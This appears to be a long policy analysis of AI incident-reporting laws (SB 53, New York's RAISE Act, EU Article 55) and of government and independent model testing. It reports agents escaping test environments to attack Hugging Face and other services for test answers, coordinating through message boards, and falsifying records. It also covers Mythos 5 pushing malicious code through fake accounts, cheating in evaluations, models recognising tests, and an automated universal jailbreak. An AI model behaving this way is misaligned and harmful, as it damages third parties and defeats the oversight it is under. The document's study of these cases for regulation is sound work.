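OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the argument of Casper and colleagues better than the tobacco story does. If developers had been required to report incidents, others might have learned in May about the messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other. But the requirement would have had to cover events that had not yet harmed anyone, and someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the messages mattered. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that even the EU's reporting duty has important gaps, and warns that a narrow reading of it could leave similar incidents unreported.

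### "Trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise California on AI. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who co-wrote the 2024 article. Casper and colleagues had criticised her and four others for omitting their company affiliations from the article. Bommasani became one of the two lead writers of the California report, which appeared on 17 June 2025.

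Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". Governments should use developers' expertise, since developers know their own models best, but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims. Part of the report's evidence that outsiders currently know too little is a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

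The report also takes a broad view of evidence. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harms that people have already observed. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, it points out, to predict that it would do enormous damage. This moves a long way towards Casper and colleagues, and the two programmes now overlap on most practical measures:

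| Measure | Casper and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developers must register frontier systems, including those they use only internally | The 2024 article supports a registry but gives regulators no definite role in it |
| Disclosure | Developers must document risks, safeguards, security and computing power | Developers should publish more about data, safety, security, testing and use |
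| Testing | An independent party must assess frontier systems | Outside experts should assess models, with better access |
| Researchers | Developers must state whether they protect good-faith testers | The law should protect good-faith testers |
| Incidents | Developers must report substantial incidents promptly | Developers must report a narrow list of harms at first; users may report too |
| Limits on development | Thin evidence can justify delay but doesn't always | The 2024 article wants strong evidence first; the California report backs no particular law |

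The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of uncertainty when a government considers binding limits. The 2024 article argues that supporters of a far-reaching restriction must first show strong evidence of the risk. Casper and colleagues reply that companies influence how much evidence exists, so a fixed high standard favours the industry. They don't propose limits themselves, and none of their fifteen measures bans building or releasing a model. In 2025 the two sides therefore disagreed less in practice than their rhetoric suggested.

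Both sides also supported many measures that governments had yet to take. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that the EU had adopted fourteen of their fifteen measures at least in part. The United Kingdom and the United States each had only one in force, a government AI institute. California has since passed a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53.

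The California report suggests that governments could excuse a developer from some mandatory incident reports if it tested its product sufficiently before release and published a summary. This is risky because it assumes that the tests checked for the right problems, which OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not. Reports after release are most valuable for problems that testing missed, so testing should not exempt a company from making them.

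The advice to begin with a narrow list of harms has a similar weakness. Such a list would probably have excluded the messages OpenAI's agents left in May, because they had not injured anyone. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a narrow list so that officials don't receive too many trivial reports, which is a real problem in other industries.

### Rules that gather knowledge and rules that restrict conduct

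Almost everyone in this debate would accept some rules whose only purpose is to gather knowledge, but a government may not be able to write such rules without also restricting what companies do.

Some of the rules would require little work from companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Casper and colleagues think that registering a few companies unnecessarily would do almost no harm.

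Independent testing is more demanding. It delays a model's release if the company must first wait for an assessor's report. The government also needs money to handle companies' reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they think the benefits probably far exceed this. A reporting system for frontier AI should cost less because far fewer companies build it, but the government will learn nothing from the reports unless it pays people to read them.

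According to Bommasani and colleagues, American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A company's record of a test result fits this description fairly well, but its opinion on whether the model could cause a catastrophe does not, even though regulators facing an uncertain risk may want that opinion most.

The distinction between requiring paperwork and regulating conduct is harder to maintain when disclosure leads to liability. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. A developer whose records showed unusually weak precautions might then lose a lawsuit, so it would have a strong reason to improve those precautions before anyone sued. Casper and colleagues intend this effect, but it means that an inexpensive paperwork rule can put heavy pressure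 on conduct, so companies have some reason to regard it as more than paperwork.

Companies could also respond by learning less. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings stricter regulation, developers will have an incentive not to look for one. They therefore prefer to base coverage on a company's spending, which it cannot reduce by avoiding a test. A law that requires companies to publish test results, but not to run any tests, creates the same incentive, so the law has to require testing as well as disclosure.

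Regulators cannot order a test for a failure they have not imagined, so they also depend on staff who voluntarily report strange events. Staff are more willing to report when their reports cannot be used to punish them. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems. But if a law made all reports of AI incidents secret, injured people might lose the evidence they need to sue. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the reports out of court but give victims access to the company's underlying records.

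Casper and colleagues also answer the fear that collecting information will lead to heavier regulation. If it does, they say, it will be because the evidence persuaded elected politicians, which is how democracy is supposed to work. This is a good reply to companies that want the public to know less. It is a weaker reply to the worry that officials will misuse what they collect, a worry that the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic has made more serious.

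Restrictions also differ in how much foresight they need. A requirement to get permission before releasing any powerful model depends on contested judgements about which models are dangerous, and it can fail to address serious risks. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in remarks republished by the advocacy group Encode, argues that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. She says barriers to release would do nothing to reduce these risks and would lengthen the time during which only the company has access to its best models.

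A narrower restriction could apply only after something had gone wrong. For example, a law could have barred OpenAI from resuming its evaluations after the takeover in early July 2026 until it could explain what the agents had been trying to do. Winter and Bullock recommend rules of this general kind, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. Lawmakers could restrict conduct this way without predicting how capable AI will become or estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The main drawback would be a delayed test, but in July 2026 the delay would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

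## What can a regulator learn from the reports companies file?

A rule that halts an activity after something goes wrong works only if somebody tells the regulator. Regulators usually rely on incident reporting, in which companies notify an authority of events that meet set criteria. Aviation authorities have learned a lot from such reports, including reports of near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Authorities that asked manufacturers in the 2000s about the risks of nanomaterials learned much less.

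### Aviation and nanomaterials

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

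The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting reports in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Experienced aviation analysts read them, remove anything that identifies the reporter, and send out alerts about urgent hazards. Under FAA policy, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

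According to NASA, its Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 100,000 reports a year in the late 2010s and has received well over 1.5 million since 1976. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send one.

Nanomaterials have structures so small, usually under 100 nanometres, that they can behave differently from the same substance in larger pieces. Companies were already selling them in the mid-2000s, but nobody knew which ones were toxic. From September 2006 to September 2008, the British environment department ran a voluntary scheme that asked companies and researchers for what they knew about their materials' properties, uses and hazards, and it received 13 submissions.

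The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a larger programme in January 2008. A year later, according to its interim report, 29 companies and trade associations had sent information on 123 materials. The EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale had not been reported. In a second part of the programme, the EPA asked companies to help produce new safety data, and only four agreed. It concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

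Companies taking part in either scheme had to do extra work and share confidential information for little in return, whereas a pilot gets legal protection for a short account of something that has just happened. France later made yearly declarations compulsory and received more than 3,000 in 2013, the first year. Those declarations mainly covered which nanomaterials each company handled, how much and for what use, so the French authorities learned who was using nanomaterials but not which ones were dangerous.

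The systems were also meant to collect different kinds of knowledge. NASA was gathering knowledge that already existed but was scattered among many people. A pilot who has nearly hit a mountain usually knows it, and an experienced analyst will understand the account. The nanomaterial schemes covered questions that were still unresolved, and many manufacturers had no answers to send.

### The reporting duties in December 2026

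Legislators have now imposed reporting duties on AI developers in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
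2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

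New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), but its reporting section does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

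| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Reportable events | The four listed above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
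| First report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What others see | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | No publication required |
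| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says New York's 72-hour deadline differs markedly from California's law.

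The state penalties apply only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers also have to report. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to report something it would rather keep secret.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports go through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

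### Was the attack on Hugging Face reportable?

The attack of July 2026 was the first big test of these definitions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, checks the attack against the states' shared definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could meet the definition only through its deception category.

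Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In their reading, the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit an escape. KQED, however, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. A material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to prove, because the attack caused so little damage.

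California officials decided the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues published their finding that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which made the case for deception much stronger. The office did not announce any change in its position, and in September it told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

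New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's definition fits better in one respect, because the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, and most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI could also have argued that copying some private code was not serious harm to property. And in July the European Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models.

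An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, KQED noted. California then had to use stronger powers to learn more. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena about a month later (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued OpenAI in mid-November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

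Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, which is much closer to what happened. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the bill didn't cover it.

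OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the attack.

### What a report would have contained

Suppose all three sets of rules had been in force and had clearly covered the attack. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible. Its public statements give a rough idea of what it could have reported by each deadline, though it may have known more than it published.

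| Rule | Deadline | OpenAI's public account by then | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 July | A pre-release model and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions | Four other services; the message boards; the agents' interest in the scorer |
| EU code | 25 July | The same | The same |
| California | 4 August | The main model was a research prototype, and agents had also used accounts on four other services | The message boards since May; the agents' interest in the scorer |

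A regulator would thus have received an incomplete account in every case, and a shorter deadline would have made it less complete. This is a stronger reason to require follow-up reports than to delay the first one, since early notice can help contain an ongoing attack. California and New York allow a company to amend its report but do not require it. If OpenAI had stopped after its first report, the state's file would still describe agents looking for answers. The EU's code handles this better by requiring signatories to send updates while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

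An earlier report would have been much more useful. If the rules had covered the takeover that OpenAI's responders discovered in early July, New York's reporting deadline would have been around 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed the evaluations. California's would have been around 19 July, almost a week after the attack ended.

Even a report filed on 7 July might not have changed anything. On the forms in both states, a company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the event involved internal use of a model. An official who read that agents had taken over a software store would probably have needed to ask why. Neither law lets the office stop the tests while it waits for an answer.

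The office could have passed the report to other parts of government. But neither law expressly provides for warning other developers, except through the anonymised summary that may appear more than a year later. In 1974 TWA did not learn of United's experience, and under these laws a warning from one AI company could just as easily fail to reach another.

### Near misses and new kinds of failure

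Three of the four American categories require actual harm. A government will generally hear about more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage even if companies don't have to report it, and as Arnold and Llerena note, it would want to know before harm on that scale occurs. Several incidents involving OpenAI's agents in May, June and early July were warnings, and all of them were near misses. One incident from May became public only in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require that incident to be reported either.

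The fourth category shows what can go wrong when lawmakers try to list dangerous behaviour in advance. They expected a model to deceive its developer. In July, the agents did use some deception, but they mostly broke into computers and cooperated with one another. To decide whether the law applied, an official would have needed to know how the agents reasoned, which took outside investigators weeks to establish. Arnold and Llerena object that reports should help officials answer such questions, so it makes no sense to require the answers before a company reports.

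They would require companies to report information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk. This would include events that were unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. The duty would cover the message boards, which surprised OpenAI's own staff.

Such a test is hard to enforce, because a company could sincerely say that nothing had surprised it, and this would be hard to disprove in court. A broad test could also produce too many reports. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board in a single week, and a separate report on each would help nobody. A workable rule would therefore let companies report related events together. It would also list some events that they must always report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or using someone else's password. Lawmakers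 could penalize companies for failing to report those events and rely on good faith for other surprises.

Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a narrow range. They would also have companies report regularly on models that the public cannot use, since most of the trouble in July came from one such model. Regular reports don't depend on anyone recognising an incident. California's requirement for quarterly summaries of "any assessment" is a start, but the law sets no minimum for what a company must assess.

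California will need new legislation to correct its definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law orders a yearly review only of which models and developers it covers. New York's office has more freedom because it can add reporting requirements, and its yearly report must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

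The duty to report falls on developers, who may not be the first to see a problem. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that some risks appear only when a bank or other regulated firm uses a system. That firm will then often notice the failure first. Neither state's law requires the firm to tell anyone, although it could file a report as a member of the public.

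### Who can interpret the reports?

NASA's analysts can picture the cockpit that a pilot describes. It is less clear that anyone at the agencies receiving AI reports could understand them as well. California's Office of Emergency Services is best known for dealing with fires and earthquakes, though its AI portal belongs to its cybersecurity centre. New York chose a department that regulates banks and insurers. The department's new office will at least have a steady income, because large developers must each pay a proportionate share of its costs.

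Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know about an attack like the one in July. Some of their questions, which they credit to Stephen Casper, are about how worrying the behaviour was, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the instructions pushed the models towards cheating. Others are about the company, such as how long it took to notice and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They would also ask when the company plans to run the model again and with what protection. The states' forms include none of these questions, and an agency without the power to investigate depends on the company's willingness to answer them.

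Officials may also be unable to pass a report to someone who understands it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws, such as Illinois's, restrict what agencies can do with companies' assessments of their internal models, even though federal security agencies might need the assessments. California can send incident reports to the federal government, but its SB 53 limits access to the internal assessments to staff with a specific need to know.

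*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team under Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. It says California still has to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents and decide how to sort it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since moved from Oxford to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so California is acquiring some of the expertise it needs.

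### Would a company rather not know?

Under any reporting duty, a company can report only what it has noticed, and close monitoring may create evidence against the company. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the owner took. If a log records that staff saw a warning, it is much easier to prove that they could have foreseen the harm.

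A simple example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's system has a hidden fault, which would cause $100 million of harm. Monitoring that would reveal the fault costs $1 million, and repairing it costs $5 million. Monitoring is clearly worthwhile for society:

- Average cost of monitoring and repair: $1 million + 10% × $5 million = $1.5 million.
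- Average harm prevented: 10% × $100 million = $10 million.

If courts made companies pay only for faults they knew about, the company would pay nothing by staying ignorant and $1.5 million on average by looking. If it had to pay for the harm whether or not it knew, it would pay $10 million on average by staying ignorant, so it would choose to look. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1992 and found that a negligence rule can also give companies enough reason to look, provided that courts consider what a company should have found out as well as what it knew.

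Companies have other reasons to monitor that the example leaves out. Faults annoy customers, and agents that a company cannot control may damage its own systems, as OpenAI's did when they crashed the software store. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July despite the lawsuits. But much of the public evidence that it should have foreseen the attack comes from the report it published in August. A company that had recorded fewer alerts, or been less willing to describe them, would have been harder to criticise.

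A badly designed reporting law can strengthen the incentive, and Arnold and Llerena see this danger in duties that depend on a company's own risk assessments. Deadlines can have a similar effect. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, which gives the company some reason to investigate slowly. New York's deadline also starts running when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which leaves less room for delay. Neither state counts from the time a competent company would have noticed the incident.

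One response is **protected reporting**, which limits the penalties for companies that disclose what they know. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies limited penalties, capped at $1 million per company, if they handed over safety studies that they should already have reported. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. The offer was so effective because the studies already existed. Protection gives a company a reason to disclose what it knows and removes one reason to avoid learning more, but it does not pay for research.

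California and New York keep incident reports out of public records, but neither law bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In California the attorney general, who can sue for penalties, may see the reports. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a client to write as little as possible. As a compromise modeled on aviation, the government could waive penalties for a near miss that a company reports promptly and did not cause deliberately, but not for an accident. OpenAI would then have benefited from reporting the takeover in early July, and would have had no protection for the later attack if it had kept quiet.

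That approach needs some adjustment for AI. The FAA protects individual pilots, who make honest mistakes and are usually at risk themselves. An AI developer can profit from taking risks, so repeated waivers might make carelessness more profitable. The FAA's limit of one violation in five years addresses a similar worry and would be easy to copy. SB 53 does protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who had only seen agents leaving each other odd notes in May would have struggled to meet that standard.

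**A duty to look for risks** would address ignorance more directly. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and keep track of serious incidents, so a company that does neither breaks the law even if it has nothing to report. SB 53 is weaker. It requires a large developer to publish a plan for identifying incidents and managing risks from internal use, and the state can penalise the developer for not following it. But the company writes the plan itself, so if it promises little monitoring, it can easily comply while doing little.

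**Penalties for failing to monitor** have some support in existing law. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court later allowed a shareholder to sue the company's directors for allegedly having no system for overseeing food safety. A court could treat an AI developer's board the same way, but only for a danger as obvious as contaminated food, because it could hardly blame directors for not monitoring something that nobody had imagined.

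### Kolt and colleagues' proposal

In 2024, before any of these state laws existed, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Several of them, including Kolt, did the work at Google DeepMind. The paper noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses or expected risks. The proposed system would cover both.

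Developers would report three kinds of information: how they build and use their models, the risks and harms they find, and the measures they take against them. Only governments would receive the first kind, which includes details of training runs that have not yet started. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive the other two. A developer would receive information only if it also contributed some. An incident report would describe what happened without revealing the model's design or training data. Kolt and colleagues call this differential disclosure.

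The examples for cybersecurity include incidents in which a system gains access to an unauthorised network or illegally accesses private data. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, whether or not it involved deception or catastrophic risk. The events of May and June would also have counted, at least as near misses. Because other developers would have received the reports, Anthropic and Google might have checked their own test environments sooner.

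Kolt and colleagues recognise that a duty to disclose test results may deter companies from testing rigorously. For voluntary reporting, they suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. They would also remove companies' names from reports shared with competitors and experts, but let governments with good security see the names. For mandatory reporting, they propose protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting, and punishing false or careless reports with the help of independent auditors.

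AI companies' reports will be harder to anonymise than pilots' reports. Hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written a given report to NASA, but only a few companies could have run 700 agents on an unreleased model. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may sometimes identify a developer from its tests. California and New York will have the same problem with their anonymised summaries, and may have to leave out the details that would make them useful.

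Under the proposal, the agencies that receive the reports would also need strong security, technical skill, independence, and the legal power and resources to respond. Kolt and colleagues describe this combination as a new "muscle" for governments. Without it, a government would be collecting secrets that it can neither protect nor use. Kolt and colleagues also do not set a minimum amount of testing, although protection from liability would make testing less risky for a company.

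### How many reports have arrived?

Nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports companies have filed under the AI laws. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later, and the EU's AI Office does not have to publish a count. At the hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

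A low number in California's summary could mean that few serious incidents had occurred, that companies had illegally failed to report them, or that companies had not looked for them. But a count of zero would most likely mean that the definition of an incident is too narrow, because in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google together acknowledged at least seven cases in which their models broke into outside systems during tests.

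## What can governments and independent evaluators learn by testing models?

Companies can report only what their employees have noticed. A government that wants to know more can test the models itself or ask an independent evaluator such as METR to test them. Either way, the tester usually needs the developer's permission, and the questions it can answer depend on how much access it gets.

### Levels of access

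Testers with the least access use the public chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model thousands of requests. Those with more access may use versions without safeguards, read the model's reasoning, question staff or examine how the company trained the model.

| Access | Question it can help answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or API | Can the model do a given task with these tools and this much time? | Whether a failure is a real limit, a refusal or a poor attempt |
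| Version with safeguards removed | How much could the model do for someone who got past its refusals? | How hard it would be to get past them |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model cheat, or notice that it was in a test? | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
| Internal documents and staff | How does the company use and monitor its models, and what has gone wrong? | Anything nobody at the company has noticed |
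| Training data and methods | Did training reward a behaviour, or teach the model to hide it? | How the model will act in conditions nobody has tried |

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, mainly through an API. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR could not establish the upper limit, and wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

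A model that completes a task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may only have needed better tools or more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate a model.

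Released models turn down many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks one for help with an attack may learn only that it refuses. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the tester also needs the protected version to see whether an attacker could get the same help from it. A universal jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

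Removing a model's safeguards makes a test more dangerous. Evaluators normally remove them for hacking tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes, and all four break-ins it covers happened during such tests.

To interpret a model's visible reasoning, testers need to know how the company built and trained the model. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR learned enough about the architecture of four companies' best models to conclude that the models could not reason through many successive steps without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Testers could not have learned either fact from the transcripts alone.

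Evaluators' access to documents and staff has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other materials. METR warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A year later, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

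A company may also learn something by preparing documents for an outsider. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic might not have found it without METR's request. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

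Access to a model's training data and methods can help evaluators explain why it behaves as it does. Suppose a company catches a model lying in a test and trains it until the lies stop. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions.

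Researchers can also study whether removing dangerous training data works as a safeguard. AISI examined this in protein models with publicly available weights. The filtering was effective and removed little else, but further training could sometimes undo it.

### What the UK institute has found

The British government founded AISI in November 2023. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

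Many of AISI's tests concern hacking. Some are capture-the-flag challenges like those in ExploitGym. Others use a cyber range, where the model attacks a simulated network and has to complete a long sequence of steps without help. In spring 2026, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

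AISI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In July it reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in an open one, which nobody can recall. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap may be different in biology.

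The scores can mislead, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In the same month, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, and AISI has released software that helps them find the important parts of long transcripts.

One of AISI's most important findings came from an accident. That summer it disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through software they trust.

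By late September AISI was testing for this behaviour in simulations, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI has also changed the security of its test environments, though it says work remains. The government's testers had failed to contain the agents, as OpenAI had, but they could now look for the same behaviour in other models.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. The better behavior would be reassuring about real use only if it came from improved training.

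An earlier AISI experiment makes it plausible that models recognize when they are being tested. In April the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its own human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI could investigate the disagreement by making its simulations more realistic in stages. If newer models behaved worse as the simulations became more realistic, test recognition would be at least part of the explanation.

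### Can institutes compare their results?

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests models for risks to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also helps develop voluntary standards.

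The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Late that year they jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models, according to AISI.

A wider group of institutes belongs to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in which members tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, since institutes cannot usefully pool their results if each measures something slightly different.

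The way a test is run can greatly change its result. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will measure a success rate of 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will measure 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the first might think the danger much smaller than one who saw only the second. Limits on computing power and the choice of tools given to the agent can also change the measured rate.

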